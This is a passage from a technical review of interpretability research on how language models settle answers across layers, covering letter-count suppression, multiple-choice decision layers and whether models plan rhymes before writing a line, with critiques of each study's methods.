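Lowering Beijing's score is useful because the model has already given that answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that late components can also remove the only right answer. They tested Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, some instruction-tuned and some not, on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the answer is 3.

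On 10,000 prompts with the answers 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, the models without instruction tuning were right about a third of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered 1, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly. Instruction tuning raised accuracy only to about 40%. (Larger models do better. By November 2025 the leading ones could count the r's in "strawberry" when asked directly, although *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that small changes to the question still tripped them up.)

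Linear probes, one for each letter, provide the evidence that the models encode the count. At the last token of the word, the probes predict the right count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, and Datta and colleagues report that this holds whether or not the model then answers correctly. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. Some of the information is therefore lost between the two tokens, before any late suppression.

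The probes may also be detecting something easier than a count. Words with three s's tend to be long, for example. Datta and colleagues tested the probes only on words not used in training, which rules out memorisation, but a rule based on length works for new words too. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the number of repeated letters alone predicted the count 59% of the time, even among words matched for length. After such shortcuts were removed as well, results in 14 of 16 models still exceeded what the word alone could explain. So many models probably do contain some real count information, but 80% overstates how much.

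To find where the right answer loses, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 wrongly answered prompts per model. They tracked the gap

$$\Delta_p = p_{\text{given}} - p_{\text{correct}}$$

between the probability of the answer the model gave and that of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last MLP block, 9 in the final attention block and 8 in the final MLP block. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the growth, about 7.5 points, came from the final MLP block. The larger and instruction-tuned models had similar profiles.

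Datta and colleagues call this suppression, but a gap in probabilities can't distinguish suppression of the right answer from support for the wrong one. Qwen answers "1" to almost everything, so its last layers may just add a fixed preference for "1" to the earlier layers' output. Activation patching gives some further support for suppression. Copying the activity of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B from a prompt where the model favoured the right count into another run made the right count 10 to 15% less favoured there. But this measure also compares the right count with other answers, so it has the same limitation. Datta and colleagues didn't remove any of the components they held responsible to see whether accuracy improved, so the right count might have lost anyway.

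*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) suggests that when a model gets a factual question wrong, weak support for the right answer can matter more than a strong rival. Ruscio and Thompson took questions that eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters got wrong, and edited the final vector in one of two ways. When they raised the right answer's component to the level typical of the model's successes, the right answer's first token ranked highest in 83 to 92% of cases. When they instead set the wrong answer's component to the level typical of a losing rival, the right answer's first token ranked highest in only 3 to 8%. The first edit requires knowing the right answer, so it doesn't show why the model failed. Even with this edit, the full answer was correct for only 31 to 38% of the edited questions.

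Late layers can also strengthen the right answer. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) studied questions on which the right answer falls behind in the middle layers and then recovers. If the late layers cause this recovery, damaging them should disrupt these answers more than others. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compressing the late layers affected 46% of the questions with a large dip in the middle layers and 8% of the others. But pruning the middle layers produced a similar contrast, 54% against 21%, so answers that dip may simply be easier to disrupt.

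### Three cities, or the category of cities?

Yan and Jia tracked only the scores of the country and of the three answers that the model went on to give. The curves for Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou could have looked much the same whether the MLP blocks raised the scores of Chinese cities in particular or of every city in the world. The plots left out cities such as Tokyo and Paris, whose scores would also have risen in the second case.

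*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examines how Pythia-2.8b answers questions with one right answer. It finds that several parts of the network contribute to the answer, though none can determine it alone. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", some attention heads attend to the name and raise the scores of words connected with Bryant, such as "basketball". They do this whatever the question is, so they also raise "basketball" when the prompt asks for a basketball player's country. Other heads attend to "plays the sport of" and raise many sports, whoever the athlete is. A third group does both. The MLP blocks at the last token also raise many sports, but raise the right one slightly less than the others. "Basketball" scores highest because it gets support from both the name and the question.

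In Pythia-2.8b, the MLP blocks raised the scores of a whole category, and MLP blocks also raised all the answers in Yan and Jia's lists. Suppose the MLP blocks add 3 to every city's score and information about China adds another 2 to every Chinese city's score. Tokyo then scores 3. Shanghai and Guangzhou score 5 each and look like two strong candidates, but only 2 of their 5 points come from information about China.

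One control is to compare Shanghai's score with Tokyo's at the same layer and position. Since some city names are more common than others, it would also help to compare Shanghai's score in the request about China with its score in the same request about Japan. If Shanghai scores the same in both, the model has raised the scores of cities in general rather than those of the correct answers.

One shouldn't expect Tokyo's score to stay at zero, even if the model does raise specific cities. Similar words have similar rows in $W_U$, which limits how freely a model can raise one without the other. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives the example of king, queen, man and woman, whose vectors form an approximate parallelogram. If it were exact, the scores would satisfy

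$$z_{\text{king}} + z_{\text{woman}} = z_{\text{queen}} + z_{\text{man}}$$

If "king" and "woman" both scored 5, at least one of "queen" and "man" would have to score 5 or more. Some of Tokyo's rise could be such a side effect, so it matters whether the Chinese cities rise more than Tokyo.

There is already some evidence that they do. When Yan and Jia cut attention to the country, the MLP blocks raised the answers' scores less, even though the word "cities" was still in the prompt. The song results are also evidence. Llama's list for Ed Sheeran was "Shape of You", "Thinking Out Loud" and "Photograph", and it's hard to see how a general category of songs would raise "Shape" and "Photograph". The film results are weaker evidence because Yan and Jia scored only the first token of each answer. Llama's first two films for Meryl Streep were "The Devil Wears Prada" and "The Iron Lady", so both got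 the same score, that of the word "The".

Ruscio and Thompson ran the missing control on their single-answer questions. They counted a right answer as readable only if its best score in the middle and later layers beat those of up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace. Among the questions that the models got wrong, the right answer passed this test 23 to 42% of the time with the logit lens. A trained probe found it in 27 to 31% of cases, against 10 to 15% for a probe trained on random labels. With eight wrong answers, chance would give about 11%. When they removed the right answer's direction at the layer where that answer was most readable, its final score relative to the answer the model gave fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits. Removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. So a specific answer that the model doesn't give can be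 readable and affect the final scores, though only in a minority of failures.

Even if Shanghai and Guangzhou both scored higher than Tokyo, that would not prove they are separate candidates, because a single direction meaning "Chinese city" could raise both scores. An experimenter would have to remove the part of the activity that represents Shanghai before the network gives its first answer, then check whether Guangzhou's score stays high. The late drop in Beijing's score shows that the network can change one city's score separately from the others, but it does this using the word "Beijing" in the prompt, which doesn't yet contain "Shanghai".

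## Multiple-choice questions: where the ranking settles

A multiple-choice question lists its candidate answers in the prompt, so experimenters know in advance which answers to track, including the ones the model won't output. If the model has to reply with a single letter, they only need to follow four scores at one token position. These questions provide the strongest evidence so far that a model's answer can be settled well before its last layer.

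### A jump at one layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They took 100 questions from each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge; QASC, which requires combining several facts; and two harder academic sets, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Every question had four options, and every prompt ended with an open bracket, so the next token should be a letter. At that position they applied the logit lens after each layer and ranked A, B, C and D by score, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. They then looked for the layer at which the letter that ranks first at the output climbs most steeply. If the ranking were random, that letter's average rank would be 2.5.

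| Model and dataset | Layer | Winner's average rank, layer before → this layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy at output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA | 25 of 36 | 2.42 → 1.01 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B, SuperGPQA | 25 of 36 | 2.22 → 1.05 | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 20 of 32 | 1.97 → 1.36 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 18 of 32 | 2.54 → 1.52 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
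| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 18 of 32 | 2.72 → 1.97 | 25% | 45% | 59% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, CommonsenseQA | 32 of 40 | 2.45 → 1.73 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

On CommonsenseQA, Qwen's top-ranked letter is right about as often as a random guess before layer 25, and as often as the final answer from layer 25 on. One caption in the paper describes these accuracies as values at the two neighbouring layers, and another describes them as means over all the layers on each side. On SuperGPQA, Qwen gets most questions wrong, yet the winner's rank drops almost as far as on CommonsenseQA, so the ranking can settle firmly on a wrong answer.

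The layer where the ranking settles is the same across datasets except on SuperGPQA, where it is 23 instead of 18 for Llama and 33 instead of 32 for Granite. Further training on 8,000 to 10,000 questions per dataset did not change the layer for Qwen, and for Llama it changed only the SuperGPQA layer, from 23 to 18. Offering three or five options did not change the layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that the layer is a natural property of the architecture and that one could remove the layers after it with little loss on such tests. Qwen may lose little, but Llama would lose 17 points on CommonsenseQA.

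### How much an average can show

The paper's formula for the layer has its sign reversed. With $\bar r_\ell$ as the winner's average rank after layer $\ell$, it selects the layer where $\bar r_\ell - \bar r_{\ell-1}$ is largest. First place is rank 1, so this difference is negative when the winner climbs, and the printed formula would select the layer where the winner loses the most ground. The text describes the opposite, and the results fit the text:

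$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell \left(\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_\ell\right)$$

For Qwen on CommonsenseQA, the difference at layer 25 is 2.42 − 1.01 = 1.41.

Even the corrected formula will find a layer in any model, because some layer must have the steepest drop in rank, even if the rank changes gradually. The size of the drop and the number of questions that share it are what matter. The averaging problem doesn't arise for Qwen, although it could have, since $\bar r_\ell$ is a mean over 100 questions. A mean rank of 1.01 is only possible if the winner was already first in 99 questions and second in the other one.

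For Llama on MMLU-Pro, the eventual winner's mean rank is 1.97 with a standard deviation of 1.05, which implies that it was in first place in only about 39 to 53 of the 100 questions. "Hard decision" is a fair description of layer 25 in Qwen, but layer 18 in Llama is just the point where the mean rank changes fastest.

A better method is to find the settling point of each question separately. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) does this with the tuned lens for five models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters on eleven datasets. In each model, the settling points clustered at similar layers for right and wrong answers. Because each question was measured separately, this clustering isn't just a product of averaging. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later, but the correlation was below 0.3 in about 80% of the combinations of model and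 dataset. The exact layers are less certain, because the tuned lens tends to show the final output too early.

In larger models the answer may emerge later. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) applied the logit lens to models of up to 32 billion parameters that reason in writing before they answer. The answer's probability was close to chance in early layers and often rose sharply only near the end. Removing the answer token's direction from the activity changed whether the answer was right in up to 55% of cases in one 32-billion-parameter model, with the largest effect in late layers. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, it did so in at most 23% of cases. The paper doesn't claim that all tasks follow this late pattern.

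### Choosing an option and writing its letter

Qwen may already have an answer before layer 25, even though accuracy there is at chance. The logit lens can only find an answer that the model already represents as a letter. Earlier layers might encode "the second option" in some other format, which layer 25 then turns into "B".

Two of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's own results suggest this. When they labelled the QASC options with roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy was 57% at layer 25 and 77% at the output, compared with 70% and 72% for letters. The questions were the same, so if layer 25 determined which option was right, it's hard to see why the labels would matter this much. Before layer 18, Llama was right 43% of the time with the labels 1 to 4 but only 28% with letters, so some information about the right option was probably there before the supposed decision.

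Activation patching can test for an answer that the lens can't reveal. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used it on questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" They copied the last token's activations, one layer at a time, from a run where "yellow" was option B into a run where it was option A.

In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching before layer 24 left the answer at A. Patching at layer 24 or later changed it to B. The logit lens showed the largest increases in the winning letter's score at layers 26 and 29, so the network contained its answer a few layers before the lens showed it clearly. Most of the effect at layer 24 came from one attention head. The same layer mattered most on HellaSwag, a harder test in which the model picks the best ending for a passage. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only between prompts that the model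 answered correctly, so the results may not hold for its mistakes.

The layers after layer 24 also slightly lowered the scores of the other letters. This could be competition between the options, but the experiment doesn't show whether those scores fall because B is ahead.

The patch at layer 24 might have carried either "second option" or "B", since the second option was labelled B. In another experiment, Wiegreffe and colleagues kept the correct option in the same position and patched from a prompt with lettered options into one with numbered options. This changed the output only from layer 29 onward. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the option's position and layer 29 the label at that position.

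Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) separated the right answer's position from its label in *MIB*, a set of standard tests for interpretability methods. Suppose the right answer is the second of four options labelled A to D in one prompt, and the fourth option, labelled Q, in another. Copying only the position from the second prompt into the first should produce D, the label of the first prompt's fourth option, while copying only the label should produce Q. The team trained a method called distributed alignment search to find the part of the model's activity that produces each change. On elementary science questions, at the best layer, copying the position gave the predicted letter 88% of the time in Gemma-2 2B and 84% in Llama-3.1 8B, and copying the label did so 94% and 99% of the time. Both models therefore use the position and the label as separate pieces of information, at least on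 questions they answer correctly.

### A score for each option

Probes can read the position of the chosen option before the model reaches the token where it must answer. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to identify the right option at the line break after the last option and in the answer prefix "Answer: (" that follows. They then shuffled the labels without reordering the options or retraining the probes. Middle-layer probes at the line break still found the right position but not the new letter, while the reverse was true of late-layer probes in the answer prefix.

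A probe can read this early signal, but the patching results suggest that the network doesn't use it in that form. Wong and colleagues took the directions that the probe reads and transferred them from one prompt to another. Doing this at the line break hardly changed the answer, while doing it at the final bracket fully restored the original answer's logit. Finding the winner's position early is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than it seems, since the probe may be detecting a by-product of the comparison.

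Wong and colleagues found a different signal that did affect the answer. They trained a yes-or-no probe to read, at the line break after each option, whether that option was correct. They then swapped the labels and moved the component the probe reads to the option that now had the original letter. In Llama-3.2-3B, the patch restored 87% of the logit that the original answer had lost through the swap, and in Qwen3-8B it restored 45%. When they matched options by wording instead of letter, the effect was close to zero. So the models seem to keep a score for each option and use it to choose the letter. This is the closest the multiple-choice evidence comes to showing several answers under evaluation at once. The scores are at four different token positions, though, so the result doesn't show four answers in one vector.

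Scores of this kind can't be the whole explanation. A model of this type processes text from left to right, so it can't score an option at its own line break if the question comes later. The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tests this by putting the options first. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct still answered 92% of elementary science questions correctly, compared with 99% in the usual order. In all three combinations of Llama model and question type it examines, the attention heads that contributed most to the right letter were nearly the same in both orders, and the top heads were identical. The post infers that models mainly use some other mechanism, even when the question comes first.

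This inference is too strong. The heads with the largest direct effect on the output are probably the ones that write the letter, and a model could use the same heads for this even if it had several ways of choosing the option. The post lists this possibility among its limitations.

The jump in the Hard Decision Layer study may therefore mark where the label becomes readable, after the option has already been chosen. One could test this by patching Qwen3-4B's activations at the last token, in the layers just before 25, between prompts that differ only in the position of the correct option. If the answer changes, the option was chosen before layer 25.

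### Collecting the letters first

All four answer letters move to the top of the vocabulary ranking before the model selects one. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues describe this as part of a general pattern they call "Guess-then-Refine" in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026). They applied the tuned lens to four open models as they read text from Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first more than 75% of the time, although these tokens made up only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early guesses.

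The tuned lens might create this pattern itself, because a common word is the safest match for the output when the activity contains little information about the next word. Gupta and colleagues tested this by training lenses in which the most common token received 1,000 times fewer updates. That token still dominated the early layers, which makes the lens a less likely cause.

On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options, the letters A to D became the top-ranked tokens in the vocabulary within the first half of the network. The leading letter then kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. When the task was to label a text's sentiment as positive or negative, "positive" was ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer.

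To check these two phases without the lens, Gupta and colleagues patched activity from a sentiment question into an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they patched early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched later ones. The change came near the layer where the lens first showed all the valid options in the top places, four for MMLU and two for sentiment.

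When A, B, C and D fill the top four places for a single question, all four are readable at the same layer and position. But we can learn little from this about the answers they stand for. The model may rank the letters highly only because the answer has to be a letter, just as it might raise the names of cities generally when asked for cities in China. Wiegreffe and colleagues found a clear case of this in Olmo. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the model first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't among the options, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29. With ordinary labels, Olmo's MLP blocks raised all four letters about equally, and attention heads produced most of the differences between them.

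### A settled winner and unsettled runners-up

After layer 25, Qwen's winning letter held its rank more steadily than the other three. In next-word prediction, first place similarly tends to settle before second, and Lioubashevski and colleagues explain this order as a series of tasks. The network first works out the top token. After a switch-like change in its activity, the following layers work out the second token while the first stays fixed. If this explanation is right, the network deals with its candidates one after another rather than developing them in parallel.

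They offer two pieces of evidence. First, a simple classifier used one layer's activity to identify which of the top five places GPT2-XL was supposedly working on, with 91% accuracy against 20% by chance. Second, they tried to turn on the switch themselves. In one text, GPT2-XL predicted "artist" after two different words, but the prediction settled at layer 25 after the first and at layer 40 after the second. They took the output of layer 25 at the first position and inserted it at the second as the input to layer 26. "Artist" then settled at layer 26. Across 200 such pairs, inserting activity from the settling layer or later often had this effect, while inserting activity from earlier layers almost never did.

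Neither result requires a switch. By definition, "artist" ranks first in activity from the settling layer onwards, but not in activity from the layer just before. Inserting the later activity may therefore just carry over the word's lead. The classifier, too, may be detecting how far the top token is ahead. In a copy of GPT2-XL with random weights, a similar classifier was right 86% of the time, where chance was 33%. That model can't have learned a series of tasks, so such a classifier can succeed without one.

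The order in which places settle also follows partly from ranking itself. If "ball" moves up from second place and overtakes "toy", both places change at once. Second place can settle before first only if a word from further down jumps over it into first place. Lioubashevski and colleagues also analysed only positions where first place had settled within the first 85% of the layers, which makes first place more likely to settle earliest.

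A simpler explanation is that all the scores keep changing together, and first place settles earliest because the leader usually has the largest margin. Suppose "toy" scores 6.0 after layer 40, "ball" 4.0 and "ribbon" 3.9, and the remaining layers can move each score by at most 0.5. "Toy" can't fall below 5.5 and the others can't rise above 4.5, so the winner is fixed, but "ball" and "ribbon" can still change places. Ignoring all other words, "ribbon" has a probability of about 10%. If its score rises to 4.4 while "ball" falls to 3.5, its probability becomes 16%. A program that always takes the top word would still output "toy", but one that samples words according to their probabilities would output "ribbon" more often.

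So the network may still carry other candidates after the winner is fixed, and its later layers may still matter. The runners-up can also be informative. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that when GPT2-XL's top token was wrong, the second token was the right next word 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, but only 17% of the time if it was still changing in the last layer. Part of this gap may come from easier passages, where the ranking settles early and the right word is more likely to be near the top.

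## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. A model can choose this word several words before writing it and fit the rest of the line to it, or it can start the line without having chosen an ending and find a rhyme when it gets there. Both methods can produce a good couplet, so researchers examine the model's activity at the line break, before it has written any of the second line.

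Nearly all the evidence concerns whether the model chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. Whether it holds several possible rhymes at once is a separate question. A model could choose "rabbit" at the line break and hold no alternative, or it could carry both "rabbit" and "habit" until the last word.

### "Rabbit" and "habit"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

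To see where "rabbit" came from, they used a transcoder. The individual units of an MLP block are hard to interpret, because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates the block using many more units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write the simplest version, which imitates one block, as

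$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h) \approx W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the block's input, $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream. Training adjusts the matrices so that the transcoder closely imitates the block while most entries of $z$ stay at zero. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was cross-layer, meaning that a feature can write to later layers as well as its own.

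An attribution graph then traces the output back to the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder, add back its errors on this prompt, and hold the attention weights fixed. Each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, so they can calculate the size of each contribution. They draw the large ones as arrows and drop the small ones. The graph describes the substitute network and only suggests what the real model does, so they check it by changing activity in the real model. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

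The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break. The word "it" at the end of the first line activated features for that rhyme, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The "rabbit" features then supported other features at the end of the second line that raise the score of "rabbit". The mention of a carrot could activate a "rabbit" feature without any rhyme, but it has no obvious connection to "habit".

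### Suppressing one word and injecting another

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the middle of the line changed as well as the end. The original line has "like a", which leads naturally to an animal. With those features suppressed, the model chose wording that leads to "habit".

In another test on the same poem, the researchers suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. They intervened at one token at a time, and the last word changed only when that token was the line break, several words before the rhyme.

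They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of them. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme with "light". One of the lines they print for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the injected feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

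The 70% result shows that the model can use a word placed at the line break but, like any steering result, doesn't show that the model normally places one there. Suppressing "rabbit" provides better evidence because that feature was already active before the intervention. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, either the transcoder had no feature for the word or the model hadn't planned one.

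### The last word and the line break

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released its weights. Several groups have run similar tests on open models instead.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from one rhyme to another. For each of ten rhymes, such as "-ight" and "-ing", they collected 85 first lines and averaged the activity at one token near the end of the line. The steering vector from "-ing" to "-ight" is the difference between the two averages, multiplied by 1.5:

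$$v = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{-ight}} - \bar h_{\text{-ing}})$$

They added this vector at one token of a new first line and let the model write the second line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word of the first line ("wing") changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues conclude that models as small as 1 billion parameters plan ahead.

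The last-word result is weaker evidence of early choice than it seems. A model that chose nothing in advance could get the rhyme sound by attending to "wing" just before writing the final word, so changing the activity at "wing" would change its rhyme too. An effect at the line break is stronger evidence, because it means the model has carried information about the rhyme past the word it came from.

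Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared these two positions in 14 models. They first trained probes to predict the rhyme word that the model would write, on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each of three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), a probe at the line break clearly outperformed one at the first word of the second line. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency. So the large models gather information about the rhyme at the line break.

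To test whether the models use it, Ma and Rui wrote pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activity at one token from the second prompt into the first, in all layers at once, and counted how often the model's second line then rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the second line ended with "someone would appear".

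| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Each figure comes from only 100 lines, 20 for each of five pairs of prompts, but the contrast at the line break is too large to be due to chance. So in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read the rhyme at the line break, although the network hardly uses it there.

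In Gemma-3-27B, patching one layer at a time showed where information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth and reached 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they copied only what these heads carry between the two positions, the model switched to the new rhyme 57% of the time. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

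### Writing towards the rhyme

A model might represent a rhyme word at the line break without that word affecting how it writes the rest of the line. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require two things of planning. The first, forward planning, is that the network represents a later word and this representation causes it to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also changes the words in between so that the later word fits.

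In the simplest case of backward planning, a model has to choose one word to fit a later one. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the profession. Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct. In that model, features for "accountant" were already active at "is".

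When Hanna and Ameisen set features like these to zero in examples that the models got right, the probability of "an" fell. In examples that the models got wrong, multiplying the features by 5 made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", perhaps because the models write "a" by default. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen stopped the other features from reacting, so "accountant" seems to raise "an" mainly through intermediate features, not just because its vector resembles the one for "an".

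Maar and colleagues found something similar with numbers. They asked Gemma3 27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and began the answer with "Now there". The model normally continues "are 3". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they instead added "is" to the prompt, it never wrote "1", so steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. This was their most striking example, and across all the test questions, steering produced the intended number in at most 9% of cases.

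For whole lines of verse, the two studies disagree. Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the last word, then asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first line. If the model had written the line to suit a rhyme in "-ick", the remaining words should suggest such a rhyme on their own. In every model, the original rhyme came back more often than expected by chance. Lines written while the model was steered toward a different rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

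Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the old rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a new one. Their 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning by their definition. They also gave each model two versions of the second line without its last word, one written normally and one written under steering. With the steering still on, the model was equally likely to finish either version with the new rhyme, so the words written under steering apparently did not prepare for it.

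The second test may not be sensitive enough to detect a small amount of preparation. The first line is still in the prompt and still steered, so the model can get the new rhyme from there whichever second line it receives. The test that removes the first line may not distinguish planning a rhyme from planning a topic. First lines that end in "-ight" are probably more often about the night, so a vector averaged over them could encode that subject as well as the sound. A line about the night would then suggest "light" even if the model had planned only its topic.

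The attribution graphs for Qwen-3 suggest that it usually chooses a rhyme when it reaches the end of the line, rather than planning one in advance. Near the end of the second line, features for "near the end of a line" become active and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. These heads carry over the sound to rhyme with, and the model then finds a word that matches it. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word was active slightly earlier, for example one for "night" before the model wrote "in the night".

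Gemma2 9B also seems to use the rhyme mostly towards the end of the line. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but usually affect the output only in the later part of that line. In four couplets, giving these two heads the outputs they would have had under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect.

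### A replication at a different token

The first version of *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported that the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku also held in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The prompt was a four-line poem missing only its final word. Jacopin suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and injected one for "around", repeating this at each token in turn. In Gemma 2 2B, the probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at every token except one, where it rose to 0.457.

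That token was the last one in the prompt, directly before the missing rhyme. The model has no line left to plan there, and the intervention only pushes it to write "around" next. A revised version from July 2026 makes this correction and adds that the same intervention has no effect at the line break in either model. The experiment therefore reproduces the sharp dependence on one token, but gives no evidence that these models choose a rhyme early.

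In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) then had the small models write a whole line. He ended the prompt at the line break before the fourth line and made the injection there. In Gemma 2 2B, "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, as in "Around the town, she went about." The line's ending still rhymed with the original poem about as often as it did without intervention. Among lines that did not contain the injected word, the number ending in the injected rhyme fell from 17 to 0. The total across all lines rose from 21 to 38 because more of them contained the injected word itself.

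Features that make a model write a word next may be the wrong ones for testing whether it has a plan, so Jacopin also ran a patching experiment that needs no features. It used pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third. Copying the full activity at the line break, in every layer, from the first poem to the second produced the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. This difference could easily be chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

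The activity at the line break differed between the paired poems, so it contained some information about the word before the break, but Gemma 2 2B didn't use this information for the rhyme. The model rhymed only 20% to 42% of the time on poems of this type, but the patch didn't noticeably disturb its usual rhymes. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely for the same test.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about which position counts as the end of the first line. It can be the last word or the line break after it, and most open models give opposite results at the two positions. Maar and colleagues count an effect at either position as evidence of planning, so they find it in every model they test. Ma and Rui look for an effect at the line break and find it in one model out of 14, though the two sets of measurements are largely compatible.

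Model size explains some of the rest. Jacopin takes Claude 3.5 Haiku to be 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models in the later paper, and Hanna and Ameisen saw planning improve with size within one family. They suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. If the model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the next prediction is no worse. Larger models may learn to plan only after they have exhausted easier ways to improve. But size can't be the only cause, because steering at the line break works in Gemma2 9B while patching there fails in Llama-3.1-70B. The architecture or training of the Gemma models probably matters too.

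The methods also detect different things. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from the word the model wrote, which can lead to a feature that represents a word long before the model writes it. Jacopin searched for features whose output vectors resemble a word's, which favours features that make the model write the word immediately. Patching doesn't require choosing features, but it replaces only one copy of the information. In Gemma3 27B, Maar and colleagues blocked attention from later tokens to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model still rhymed well when either one was blocked and did badly only when both were. Patching the line break alone could therefore have no effect even if the model chose its rhyme early.

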